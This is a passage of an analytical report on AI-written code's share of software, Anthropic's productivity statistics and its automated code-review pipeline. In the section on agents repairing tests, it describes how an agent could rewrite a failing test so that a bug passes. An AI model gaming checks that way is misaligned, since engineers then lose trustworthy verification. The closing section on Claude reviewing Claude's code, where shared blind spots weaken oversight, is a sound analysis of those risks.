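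The best independent measurement is from Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*. They trained a program to recognise AI-written code, then ran it on code from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their projects. This method doesn't rely on companies or programmers to report how much they use AI.

To train such a program, called a classifier, they collected Python functions (short, self-contained blocks of code) from 2018, before any AI model could write decent code. They added some later human examples because programming styles change. For the AI examples, they had one language model describe each human function in English and a second write a new function from the description. The two functions in each pair did much the same thing, so the classifier had to learn differences in style rather than subject. Another program turned each function into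 a long list of numbers representing its words, its comments and the way data moved through it. The classifier used these numbers to estimate whether AI had written the function.

On functions it hadn't seen before, the classifier had a ROC AUC of 0.964, which means it would rate a random AI-written function as more likely to be AI than a random human-written one about 96% of the time. This is very good, but the researchers generated the AI functions in the test themselves. Programmers edit what AI gives them, and newer models may write in a different style.

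In the version of their study published in *Science*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues analyzed more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers. A commit is a saved set of changes, usually smaller than a pull request. The researchers estimate that AI was writing 29% of new Python functions in the United States. Their estimates were 24% for France, 23% for Germany, 20% for India, 15% for Russia and 12% for China, according to the Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*.

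The data stop at the end of 2024. That was before the release of Claude Code and more than two months before Amodei's prediction, although the abstract says "currently" and the institute's headline is in the present tense. So the 29% can't tell us what happened by September 2025. It does tell us how far the world had to go. The US share had taken about two years to rise from 5% to 29%, and on this reading Amodei needed it to triple within nine months, in every country that writes a lot of code. A few slow adopters would be enough to keep the average down. If a third of the world's code came from programmers who used AI for only 30% of it, the worldwide share couldn't exceed 77% even if everyone else had stopped typing altogether. (The study covers only public Python projects, so it could be a poor guide to code inside companies, though its US figure is close to Google's and Microsoft's.)

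In early September 2025, the technology news site The Information asked Claude to grade the prediction, and Claude gave it an F. Citing industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys isn't strong evidence, but the estimates were probably about right. The founder of an AI startup told The Information that 90% was believable for front-end code, the part of a website or app that users see and click on. He thought the share was significantly lower for the code running behind the scenes.

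AI-written code spread quickly after that, but the newer studies don't give its worldwide share. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) analysed about 302,600 commits attributable to one of five AI tools, including Claude and GitHub Copilot, and found a sharp increase from mid-2025. The researchers chose the 6,299 projects because AI had contributed to them, so the results don't represent GitHub as a whole. Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions reports that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity more than doubled between late 2025 and spring 2026. That doesn't show how much of the code AI wrote, since a project presumably counts whether an agent wrote all of it or changed one file.

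The twelve-month deadline is harder to judge. A few days after it passed, John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, revisited the prediction expecting to make fun of it. In *Claim Chowder* (2026), he instead decided that Amodei was wrong only in being "too facile". Gruber thought AI might well be generating 90% of the lines of code written that day, and that the true share was probably higher. But he didn't think AI was simply writing the lines that programmers would otherwise have written, because people were using it to make apps and services that nobody would have built before.

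AI's share of the world's code could reach 90% without people typing any less. If an engineer types her usual 1,000 lines and Claude adds 9,000, Claude has written 90% of the total. ITPro described the prediction as being about 90% of the code "previously churned out by software developers", but AI wouldn't replace any of that code if its share grew this way.

Gruber offered no data for his 90%, and he was counting every line that AI generates, including apps that someone makes for fun and opens once. His figure is plausible for that total, but it would be much harder to believe for the code that banks, hospitals and phone networks run on, which Amodei seemed to be talking about in March 2025. Gruber's account also fits Anthropic less well than it fits the rest of the world. Claude has written a lot of extra code at Anthropic, but many of the company's engineers say they have nearly stopped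 typing code themselves, so it has also replaced human-written code.

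## Code volume, staff surveys and engineers' productivity

Claude writes most of the code at Anthropic, including a lot that nobody would otherwise have written. That doesn't necessarily mean the engineers get more done. Anthropic's main published evidence on whether they do is counts of the code they merge and surveys in which staff estimate their own productivity. I expect both to exaggerate the gain, though it was very probably large by early 2026.

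### Merged code per engineer

From 2021 to 2024, the number of lines of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day stayed about the same. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code itself instead of only suggesting code for people to copy and paste. By the second quarter of 2026, according to Anthropic's June essay, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation non-profit METR, gives values for the previous two quarters (Kwa 2026).

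| Period | Code per engineer per day, as a multiple of 2024 | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 to 2024 | About 1 throughout | Anthropic |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.5 | Kwa |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8 | Kwa |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8 | Anthropic |
| Third quarter of 2026 | More than 45 | Amended prospectus, in Europa Press |

(The essay's opening compares the second quarter with "2021-2025" instead. That is probably a slip, since output was already rising in 2025.)

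The last figure is very surprising because it means code per engineer grew 5.6-fold in a single quarter, from 8 to 45 times the 2024 level. It had grown 2.3-fold from the fourth quarter to the first and 1.4-fold from the first to the second. At the average pace of those two quarters, it would have reached about 14 times the 2024 level in the third.

Anthropic may not have measured the two figures in the same way. It published the figure of 8 in early June, before the quarter was over, so the figure for the full quarter was probably higher. The prospectus figure, as Europa Press translates it, is an average volume of code per engineer, and "volume" might include deleted lines as well as new ones. The June chart counts code per "active contributor", which Kwa reports means anyone who had contributed code in the past twelve months. That would include people who aren't engineers and made only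 one small change.

That last difference could matter quite a bit. If 1,000 engineers merge 95,000 lines a day and 500 other employees merge 5,000, the average is about 67 lines per contributor. Dividing all the code by the number of engineers gives 100.

A few very heavy users could also pull up the average. If nine engineers out of ten merge eight times as much as in 2024 and the tenth merges 378 times as much, the average is 45 times. This explains the jump only if the June figure describes the median engineer, which is unclear because the essay uses both "typical" and "on average" for it.

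Some of the jump is probably real, because Anthropic's staff were running many more agents by the summer. According to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report on a later Anthropic study, AI agents' total working hours overtook those of employees in March 2026. By August, the agents that employees directed were working six hours for every employee hour, not counting agents that ran on their own. Agent hours had therefore grown about sixfold or more in five months. A several-fold increase in merged code over the summer is believable, though merged code needn't rise in step with agent hours, and I wouldn't draw a trend line through 8 and 45.

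### The lines that Claude doesn't get credit for

In the second quarter, the lines not credited to Claude came to about 1.6 times an engineer's entire 2024 output (20% of 8 times). At 45 times the 2024 output and a 90% share for Claude, they come to 4.5 times. If 8 and 45 are exact, both results are upper limits, because Anthropic gave Claude's share as "more than" 80% and 90%.

Engineers are very unlikely to have been typing 4.5 times as much code as they did before they had Claude. An engineer who still typed as much as in 2024 would have typed an eighth of her merged code in the second quarter and about 2% in the third. So unless Claude's share was much higher than 90%, most of the uncredited lines in September must have been auto-generated or missed by the attribution program.

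Both would grow with the total. If the program misses one in every twenty lines that Claude writes, then in the second quarter the missed lines equal about 0.4 times an engineer's 2024 output, but in the third quarter they equal more than twice that 2024 output. This makes it more likely that Claude's true share of the code written by either Claude or people was well above 90% by September.

### Why more code isn't the same as more work

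Anthropic warns that its figure of 8 is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because counting lines of code measures quantity rather than quality. It also says it doesn't reward staff for how many lines they write, so they have no direct reason to pad their code.

Claude might still write more lines than a task needs. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers added an estimated 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI as when they couldn't. If Anthropic's new code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, which is Kwa's rough central estimate, an eightfold increase in lines is only about a 4.4-fold increase in code after removing the excess length. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much of the growth within 2026, because AI was already writing most of the code by late 2025 and the newer models don't seem much wordier.

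Commits are less sensitive to wordiness, since a long commit and a short one each count once. At Anthropic, commits per engineer rose to 5.1 times their December 2025 level, according to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the same study. 华尔街见闻 describes this as growth over six months. Merged lines rose about 3.2-fold between the fourth quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, so engineers weren't just making each change longer. (December may have been a quiet month, which would exaggerate the rise in commits.)

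*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) contains better evidence than any company-wide total, which can rise because the company hires faster engineers or starts a large project. Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools.

According to PyTorchKR, the code analysis compared 192 engineers who had adopted coding agents with 74 who hadn't. Adoption was counted from an engineer's first month with at least five agent sessions. The analysis then compared the change in that engineer's output with the change in other engineers' output over the same months. This method removes lasting differences between people and anything that affected everyone in a particular month. Engineers added much more code after they adopted agents.

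The researchers acknowledge that engineers didn't adopt agents at random. An engineer who starts building a new product in May might take up agents because of it, and she would have written more code that month even without them.

They also compared code that agents wrote with code that the same person had typed in the same month and directory. People deleted or reversed both kinds at similar rates. This is weak evidence against the idea that the extra code is rubbish, because people have little reason to delete things that go unused, such as a chart that nobody opens.

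### What Anthropic's staff reported

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about their use of Claude, and it published the results that December in *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025). On average, respondents said that they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. They estimated that a year earlier they had used it in 28% of their work and that it had made them 20% more productive. One in seven thought that Claude had more than doubled their productivity.

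The sample probably leaned towards enthusiasts. Anthropic got 68 of the responses by posting the survey in internal chat channels, where people with strong opinions about Claude were more likely to answer. The other 64 came from 207 people it contacted directly. Respondents were not anonymous, and all of them worked for Anthropic, which sells Claude. The figures for the previous year also depend on people's memories, so the apparent rise from 20% to 50% is weaker evidence than the 50% figure.

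Anthropic backed up the survey with a count of merged pull requests per engineer per day, which rose by 67% when the engineering organisation adopted Claude Code. This roughly fits a 50% gain, but engineers could also merge more pull requests by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. When it later announced its customer tool, Anthropic called pull requests alone "an incomplete measure" but a close proxy for what engineering teams want.

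In the more detailed answers, people reported spending slightly less time on most kinds of task and producing considerably more, which helps explain the gain. Some spent more time on tasks with Claude, usually because they had to clean up its code or work out how it functioned. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. In August 2025, then, most were still working closely with Claude, much as the engineer in the PDF example did.

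Respondents also estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude wouldn't have happened without it. Since they used Claude in 59% of their work, that is about 16% of everything they did. If someone produces 50% more, and 16% of their total output is work they would otherwise have skipped, they produce only about 26% more of the work they would have done anyway. This calculation is rough because it combines averages from different questions, but it shows why a survey has to specify which work to count.

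In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from across its research teams. It asked how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model than those available the previous August, compared with what they would produce without AI. It told them to consider only the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about 4 times as much.

It would be a mistake to say that productivity gains had therefore gone from 50% to 300% in seven months. The August figure is an average across engineers and researchers, while the March figure is the middle answer from research staff to a different question. Anthropic thinks the true gain in March was somewhat below 4, partly because many respondents may not have considered the question carefully. (Ryan Greenblatt has used the 4 to estimate how far AI speeds up AI progress as a whole, which is another matter.)

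### How wrong developers can be about their own speed

Anthropic's other reason for caution was METR's research. In the 2025 trial, METR recruited experienced open-source developers and randomly chose which of their tasks they could use AI for. If the developers had chosen for themselves, they might have used AI only on the easy tasks, which would have exaggerated the speedup. According to Kwa, the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them down by about 20%.

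So they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made an error of the same size, the 50% gain from August 2025 would disappear. The March 2026 figure would fall from 4 to about 2.7, which is still a large gain.

There is no strong reason to expect exactly the same error, though. METR's developers knew their codebases extremely well, and Kwa attributes part of the effect to their inexperience with AI. Anthropic noted in its December study that AI did badly in the trial when codebases were large and complex or the work depended on unwritten knowledge, and that its own staff said they generally kept such tasks for themselves. This is a reasonable explanation of why Anthropic's engineers might have avoided the slowdown, but it doesn't explain why the developers in the trial failed to notice it, so Anthropic's engineers could still misjudge how much time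 they save.

The trial is out of date as a measure of AI coding tools, because the developers in it used models from early 2025, before agents could work alone for hours. METR later found that it couldn't run the same kind of trial again because developers too strongly preferred working with AI. Such a trial needs people who will do some of their tasks without AI. If they refuse, or hold back the tasks on which they would miss AI most, the trial is left with the work where AI helps least.

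METR also surveyed a wide range of engineers and researchers, who estimated their own gain at about 2 times, Kwa reports. That is half of what Anthropic's researchers said in March, and both figures have the weakness of relying on people's own estimates.

METR (2026) also tried estimating time savings from records of coding-agent sessions. A language model read each record and estimated how long the work would have taken a person. On average, its estimates were within a factor of two or three of people's own, but METR could check only 34 samples. Differences that large are big compared with the gain METR was trying to measure, though the errors would partly cancel out over many sessions unless the model's estimates were consistently too high or too low.

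### Amdahl's law

Engineers do plenty of things besides write code. They talk to colleagues, decide what to build, wait for experiments and check results. Anthropic's June essay cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about what happens when only part of a process gets faster. If that part took a fraction *p* of the original time and becomes *s* times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*).

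Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week and spends 40% of them, or 16 hours, on coding. If coding becomes eight times faster, it takes her 2 hours. The other 24 hours of work haven't changed, so she finishes in 26 hours what used to take 40, which makes her 40 / 26 = 1.54 times as fast. If coding took no time, she would still need the 24 hours, so her overall speed-up cannot exceed 40 / 24 = 1.67. Making coding 45 times faster instead of 8 would raise her overall speed-up only from 1.54 to 1.64.

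This is a good reason not to read "eight times as much code" as "eight times as productive". It also makes the March poll look high, unless AI was speeding up a lot of work besides coding. To work four times as fast, this engineer would have to finish her week's work in 10 hours. Even with coding down to 2 hours, she would have to do the other 24 hours of work in 8, or three times as fast.

AI also speeds up some of the work other than coding. In the August 2025 survey, 55% of respondents used Claude every day for debugging and 42% used it to understand existing code. If AI makes the other 24 hours of work twice as fast, the engineer in the example finishes in 14 hours and is 2.86 times as fast overall. But respondents reported the smallest gains for design and planning, and a threefold gain across everything except coding would have been a lot to expect in March 2026.

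Agents also create work for the people who use them. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. That is 300,000 words in 20 hours, at the researchers' assumed reading speed of 250 words a minute. In a sample of chats sorted by an automated classifier, the share about managing agents, rather than doing the task itself, rose from 10% to 22%. Managing agents includes writing instructions for Claude and building dashboards to track it.

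People are often slower than the agents, too. PyTorchKR reports that about 80% of the time in interactive sessions went on waiting for a person to respond. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, describes the 80% as a share of the delays, which is a weaker claim. If a session lasts an hour and has ten minutes of delays, it means eight minutes of waiting instead of 48. The same article reports that the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. On either version, faster agents would help less than faster answers from people. (Code review has become a bottleneck for much the same reason.)

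### What eight times as much code implies

The calculation for the 40-hour week assumes that each new feature needs the same amount of coding, discussion and planning as before, which Anthropic's own figures contradict. If that were true and only coding had become faster, the engineer would merge at most 1.67 times as much code, because the rest of her work on each feature would take as long as before. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much. Either AI had also sped up the rest of their work enormously, or they were doing much more coding for each hour of other work.

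Kwa's analysis allows for the second possibility. It begins with a simple model from economics in which code and other work both contribute to a researcher's output, and more of one can partly make up for less of the other. If coding originally took half of a researcher's time, and code output rises eightfold while other work stays the same, the total rises by

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times.

With coding at 40% of the job, the same formula gives 2.3, compared with 1.54 from Amdahl's law. The results differ because Amdahl's calculation treats code as useless without a matching amount of other work, while Kwa's gives the extra code some value. For example, a researcher who can get code with little effort might run six versions of an experiment instead of thinking hard about which one to run. The extra five are worth something, though less than the first.

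It's hard to know how far additional code can replace other work, so Kwa tried a range of assumptions. The plausible ones all gave an answer between about 2.75 and 2.91. If code is a poor substitute for other work, AI must have made coding extremely fast for people to merge so much of it, which leaves them a lot of time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, a smaller gain in coding speed is enough, because people choose to spend more of their time on code. These two effects nearly cancel when code output is about 7.4 times the old level, which is close to the 8 in this case. They wouldn't cancel at the September figure of 45, so we can't simply put that into the same formula, which would give 6.7.

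The value of the code matters more than the choice of formula. Kwa gets 2.3 to 2.7 after allowing for AI to speed up low-stakes code more than important code. Also allowing for wordiness lowers the range to 1.8 to 2.1. Researchers might also be making things that are fun to make but do little for their research. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5 from coding agents alone, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree.

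I think the evidence best supports a productivity gain of around 2 to 3 times for Anthropic's research staff in spring 2026. That is lower than their own median answer, which Anthropic itself expected to be too high, and it doesn't require an eightfold increase in useful work. There is less evidence about engineers on the main products, because the March poll didn't cover them and Kwa's model is about researchers.

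Some of the new work is clearly useful. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to the system through which other companies' software sends requests to Anthropic's models, cutting one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work, mostly because fixing other people's bugs requires keeping track of a lot of unfamiliar code.

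Amdahl's law doesn't limit the gain from work like this, because no engineer was spending time on it before. But crediting the engineer with four years of output would be wrong, because Anthropic could have assigned someone to those bugs at any time and had apparently decided that other work was more important. The fixes were probably worth far more than the time she spent supervising Claude, but less than four years of an engineer's other work.

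## How Anthropic reviews code that Claude writes

Claude writes code much faster than people can read it. In February, Mike Krieger described pull requests of 2,000 to 3,000 lines, which were already too long for an ordinary code review. Anthropic's engineers have merged far more code since then. During 2026, the company handed most of the checking to Claude and automatic tests. By October, some changes to Claude Code did not need a person's approval.

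### Why long changes are hard to review

Reviewers check whether the code does what its author intended and how it handles unusual cases, such as an empty file or two people pressing the same button at once. They also look for security holes and for code that works today but will confuse the next engineer. Missing code, such as a check that nobody wrote, is especially easy to overlook because a pull request marks only the lines that changed.

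Long code is harder to review because many bugs come from two distant pieces of code that are each fine alone. If line 80 stores a time in seconds and line 2,100 reads it as milliseconds, the reviewer has to remember line 80 when she reaches line 2,100 to notice the mismatch.

The best-known measurements come from Cisco, twenty years before it hosted Krieger. For *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006), Jason Cohen analysed 2,500 reviews there, covering 3.2 million lines of code. Reviewers found fewer faults per 1,000 lines in larger changes, and Cohen recommended reviewing no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time. Reviewers did best at under 300 lines an hour, missed a lot at over 500, and became much less effective after 60 to 90 minutes. (Cohen's company sold code review software. Large changes may also contain more routine code, with fewer faults to find.)

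A reviewer who reads 500 lines an hour needs five hours to read a 2,500-line pull request. At 300 lines an hour, it takes eight hours and twenty minutes, or six sittings of up to 90 minutes. A more typical 200-line change takes between 24 and 40 minutes at these rates.

The total amount of code to review each day matters too. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024, which a colleague could read in 12 minutes at the faster rate. The colleague would need 96 minutes a day at eight times that output, and nine hours at 45 times, the multiple Anthropic reported for the third quarter of 2026. Nine hours is longer than a normal working day, so either people skim most of the code or something other than a person reads it.

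### Krieger's July account of delegating by goal

Krieger talked about this on 2 July 2026 at the AI Engineer World's Fair, a conference for people who build software with AI. According to AI Engineer's *How Anthropic Builds* (2026), he used to break an idea into steps and guide the model through them. With the newer models, he describes the result he wants, lets Claude work, and discusses the trade-offs afterwards.

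This saves a lot of time, but it also removes one way engineers used to learn what was in their code, which was by guiding each step as the design took shape. An engineer who states only the goal doesn't see most of the decisions until the work is finished, when there may be thousands of lines of code.

In the transcript *How Anthropic Builds* (Krieger and swyx, 2026), the interviewer asked whether code review was holding Anthropic back. "We are definitely still bottlenecked on review," Krieger replied. He thought lack of time was only part of the problem, because people struggled even to form a clear idea of what they were building, and sending a colleague 2,000 lines of code didn't help much. His teams had started also sending an explanation of each change's purpose and trade-offs, written with Claude.

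Krieger said he didn't read every line of the pull requests he received. Instead, he asks Claude to investigate the questions he would have about the code. For important changes, a person still directs the review. For cosmetic ones, he is willing to "fix forward", which means merging the change and correcting any problem later.

Asking questions is probably a better use of an hour than skimming 2,500 lines. But the reviewer only gets answers to questions she thinks of, and the explanation describes what Claude meant the code to do. In the PDF example, Claude might correctly say that the export is supposed to leave out the user's uploads, while the code still includes images the user pasted into the chat. To catch that, she would have to export a chat with a pasted image, or have a test that does.

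### What happens to a pull request

In February, Krieger described using a second Claude as an "adversarial" reviewer, instructed to find reasons to reject the code. The reviewer normally works in a separate context, so it doesn't see the conversation that led the first Claude to treat the code as correct. For large migrations, Anthropic describes using two such reviewers and a third agent to settle disagreements.

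On 9 March, Anthropic began offering customers a version of the code review system it runs on nearly all of its own pull requests. Several agents look for bugs at the same time, then check each suspected bug to remove false alarms. The system ranks the remaining bugs by severity and posts them on the pull request. A review takes about 20 minutes on average and costs a customer $15 to $25, according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026). The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% before it used the system to 54% afterwards.

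Pull request size seems to affect this reviewer as well. It reported an average of 7.5 issues on pull requests of more than 1,000 lines and 0.5 on those of fewer than 50. That is fewer than 7.5 issues per 1,000 lines in the large pull requests and more than 10 in the small ones. As with Cohen's figures, the reason may be that the large ones contain more routine code or that Claude misses more in them.

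By October the Claude Code team had built a longer series of checks, which Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, describes in order. Suppose the engineer from the PDF example is adding her button to Claude Code's desktop app:

1. Before she opens a pull request, Claude runs the tests, builds the app and runs a linter, a program that flags suspicious or untidy code. A second agent reads the changes in a fresh context.
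2. Once she opens it, automatic tests run on every type of computer that the app supports. A failure blocks the merge.
3. Claude's review agents look for bugs and vote on one another's findings, and a separate review looks for security holes. An unresolved finding from either one also blocks the merge.
4. A classifier rates how risky the change is and decides whether it needs approval from two people, one or nobody. Changes to certain files always need a person.
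5. The merge queue tests the change once more.
6. Anthropic's own employees get the button first, and then it goes out to customers gradually. The engineer and a colleague on call watch for problems and can quickly turn it off.

The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved. That person can be the author, so often nobody else would look at the code.

Wang considers human reading a crude measure of how safe a change is. That is fair, since people often approve bad code. In one of Anthropic's examples, a one-line change looked routine but would have broken the login checks for a whole service. Claude flagged it, and the engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught it. The example also shows how hard the classifier's task is, because a one-line change can be among the most dangerous of the day.

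Cat Wu, who leads product for Claude Code, described in July how the team gradually reduced human review (Willison, 2026, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*). At first, people reviewed everything. Once the automated reviewer was catching every issue in certain files, the team stopped requiring a person to review those files. Critical parts of the product still have a code owner, a named engineer who must approve any change to them. After an incident, the team adds the pull request that caused it to a set of tests that later versions of the automated reviewer must pass.

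"Every issue" means every issue that somebody knew about. If people had found 60 issues in a group of files and Claude had caught all 60, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 5%. (With no misses in *n* independent trials, the upper end of a 95% confidence range is roughly 3/*n*.) Once people stop reviewing those files, the team also loses its easiest way to notice if Claude starts missing issues, and has to rely more on incidents.

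Anthropic has since begun selling this arrangement too. In March it told customers that approving a pull request was "still a human call". In November it released a test version of Claude Ship, which lets agents approve changes, and warned that the service may "miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues" (Kobie, 2026, *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*).

### Agents that repair tests

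Katelyn Lesse, who runs Anthropic's platform engineering team, described a more cautious approach on 20 October at a conference held by the software company Grafana Labs. Lesse said that Claude writes all of the team's code, but that engineers first design the systems and decide how to verify them. *Anthropic 平台工程团队全面采用 Claude 编码* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the talk, adds that agents can already repair tests without human involvement. The company was still considering how to let them change the actual codebase directly, and its engineering managers were wary. So we can't infer how the rest of Anthropic works from the Claude Code team's practice in October.

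Letting agents repair tests can hide bugs, even if the agents don't change the product itself. A test can fail because it is out of date or because somebody has broken the code. Suppose a test checks that a $100 withdrawal from an account holding $50 is refused. If a new change lets the withdrawal through, an agent could "repair" the test by rewriting it to require that the withdrawal succeed, and every check would then pass with the bug still in place. For migrations, Anthropic recommends having adversarial agents confirm that rewritten tests are no weaker than the originals, and running the tests on deliberately broken code to make sure they fail.

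Lesse's main example was moving a large codebase from Python to Rust, a language whose programs need much less computing power. Engineers designed the method for checking the result, and agents did most of the detailed work, including much of the checking. The codebase was probably the Messages API, which customers' software and Anthropic's own apps use to send requests to Claude.

Claude wrote a first version of the core of that system in about a week, according to Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026). TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026) reports that getting it ready for customers then took months of testing and human review. A model that wrote the first version instantly would therefore have saved only about a week.

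The checking took so long because customers depend on behaviour that no test covers. For example, a customer's program might look for the exact wording of an error message and break if Claude improved it. Anthropic therefore used the old system as the standard for the new one, and teams of agents found and fixed differences between the two. This is a strong check because the old system's output doesn't depend on Claude's judgment of the new code.

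Krieger used the same idea when he had Claude convert an internal tool from Python to 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. Claude ran seven realistic tasks on both versions and treated any difference as a bug. It then wrote more tests and ran them four nights in a row, presumably continuing past the weekend, and found small problems that nobody would have thought to list.

Another Anthropic engineer, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to convert Bun, a program that Claude Code runs on. Claude wrote about a million lines in less than two weeks, and the converted code passed all of Bun's existing tests before it was merged. Nineteen things that used to work were then found to be broken, and Anthropic reports that it has fixed them all. That is very few for a million lines, but Bun had an unusually large set of tests, which missed all nineteen.

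### Anthropic's evidence on quality

Anthropic's most specific evidence comes from testing its automated reviewer on the bugs behind past failures of claude.ai, its chat application. The reviewer would have caught about a third of them before release, according to the company's June essay.

Catching a third of these bugs is better than it sounds, because they had already got past the author, the existing tests and probably a human reviewer, so the easy ones were no longer in the sample. If those earlier checks had stopped 90 out of 100 serious bugs, the automated reviewer would have caught about three of the remaining ten.

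There are several reasons not to read more into this result. Anthropic doesn't give the number of incidents or explain what counted as catching a bug. A warning prevents an incident only if an engineer acts on it, which is less likely when there are many warnings. The result is also very weak evidence of how well Claude reviews its own work. Anthropic presents the bugs as its engineers' mistakes that Claude now catches, so people seem to have written most of that code. Claude might catch a smaller share of its own bugs.

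The essay's evidence on whether Claude's code is well written comes from staff opinion. Many employees thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. A caption in the essay makes the same claim as a plain fact, but the text acknowledges that staff don't all agree. They read both kinds of code every day, so their opinion is worth something. But we don't know how many of them hold it, and they usually know which code is Claude's. Anthropic could test this fairly easily by asking engineers to rate changes without telling them who wrote them. (Wilmers and colleagues' finding that people deleted both kinds of code at similar rates is some support for rough equality.)

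The essay gives success rates for Claude Code sessions as evidence of whether the code works. On the most open-ended tasks, the rate reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model decided which sessions had succeeded, partly by whether the user had needed to correct anything, so a session with a bug that nobody noticed would count as a success. A figure from March, that engineers marked fewer than 1% of the automated reviewer's findings as incorrect, has a similar problem because it doesn't count doubtful findings that engineers ignored.

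Reverts are better evidence because they show what happened after the merge. Reverting a change means removing it from the codebase, usually because it broke something. Wang reports that between June and September 2026, the number of pull requests merged to Claude Code's codebase more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. If the team went from 20 reverts in 1,000 pull requests to 24 in 2,000, for example, its revert rate would have fallen from 2% to 1.2%, but people would still have slightly more broken changes to deal with.

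The revert rate can fall for other reasons. Engineers may be splitting their work into smaller changes, or fixing faults with new changes where they once would have reverted the old ones. September's changes had also had less time to cause problems when Wang published in mid-October. Still, if Claude's reviews were letting through a lot of bad code, the rate would probably have risen. Some faults do get through. In April, Anthropic traced a series of complaints about Claude Code's quality to three separate changes.

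### Studies from outside the company

Most outside studies in 2025 found more problems in AI-written code than in human-written code. That December, CodeRabbit, a company that sells AI code review, compared 320 open-source pull requests that showed signs of AI help to 150 that didn't. It found 10.8 issues per pull request in the first group and 6.5 in the second. CodeRabbit counted the issues with its own AI tool, and the two groups may have contained different kinds of work.

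For its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report*, the security company Veracode gave 80 programming tasks to more than 100 models. The models introduced a known type of security flaw 45% of the time. Veracode chose tasks that could be completed either securely or insecurely, so the figure doesn't apply to all AI-written code. In a 2025 survey by the security company Aikido, one in five heads of information security blamed AI-written code for a serious incident, ITPro reports. The survey gives no comparable figure for human-written code.

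*Debt Behind the AI Boom*, the 2026 study of AI-written commits, ran automatic checkers on the code before and after each commit. For every AI tool, more than 15% of commits introduced at least one issue. About nine in ten issues concerned style or structure. About a quarter of the issues the researchers followed were still in the code at the end. The study had no matching sample of commits by people, so we can't say whether this is worse than usual.

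*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe et al., 2025), the study closest to Anthropic's case, examined 567 pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code in 157 open-source projects. Maintainers merged 84% of them, compared with 91% of similar pull requests written by people, a fairly small gap given that Claude Code was only months old.

In 2025, the software analytics company Faros AI studied records from more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, and their reviews took 91% longer. Teams that adopted AI early may differ in other ways, but the result fits what Krieger and Anthropic's essay say about review becoming a bottleneck.

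The defect rates probably don't apply to Anthropic in late 2026. Most of these studies tested models that were a year or more behind the ones its engineers now use, and few open-source projects put a change through six stages of checks. The review-time result applies better because it depends on how fast people read, which newer models don't change. The pressure on reviewers has also grown. Wang reports that changes to Anthropic's main codebase rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 in September, and Anthropic's *Agentic coding is straining CI* reports that automatic test jobs grew 25-fold in six months.

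### Whether Claude can catch Claude's mistakes

If Claude misunderstands something when writing code, another Claude may misunderstand it the same way when reviewing the code. Extra reviews by Claude would then add much less protection than they seem to.

Repeated reviews by Claude can remove many careless slips, but not the faults that every instance of Claude misses. Suppose some code contains 100 faults and a single review catches half of them. If each review were independent, a second would leave 25 faults and a third about 12. But if Claude never notices 30 of the faults, and a review catches 50 of the other 70, the first review leaves 50, the second leaves about 36, and further reviews never leave fewer than 30. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one Claude Code pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight.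 After that many rounds in this example, a person who caught half of the remaining 30 faults would remove more than the previous forty-odd rounds had.

Using another company's model as the reviewer might help less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two wrong models can easily agree by chance on multiple-choice questions, so the figure for code could be quite different.

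People share blind spots too. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write a program to the same specification, then ran a million tests on each version. Several versions failed on the same test far more often than expected by chance. Claude's reviews of its own code should therefore be compared with people's reviews of code written by people, and Anthropic hasn't published results for either. It could get them by planting known faults in code that Claude wrote and in code that people wrote, then counting how many the reviewer finds in each.

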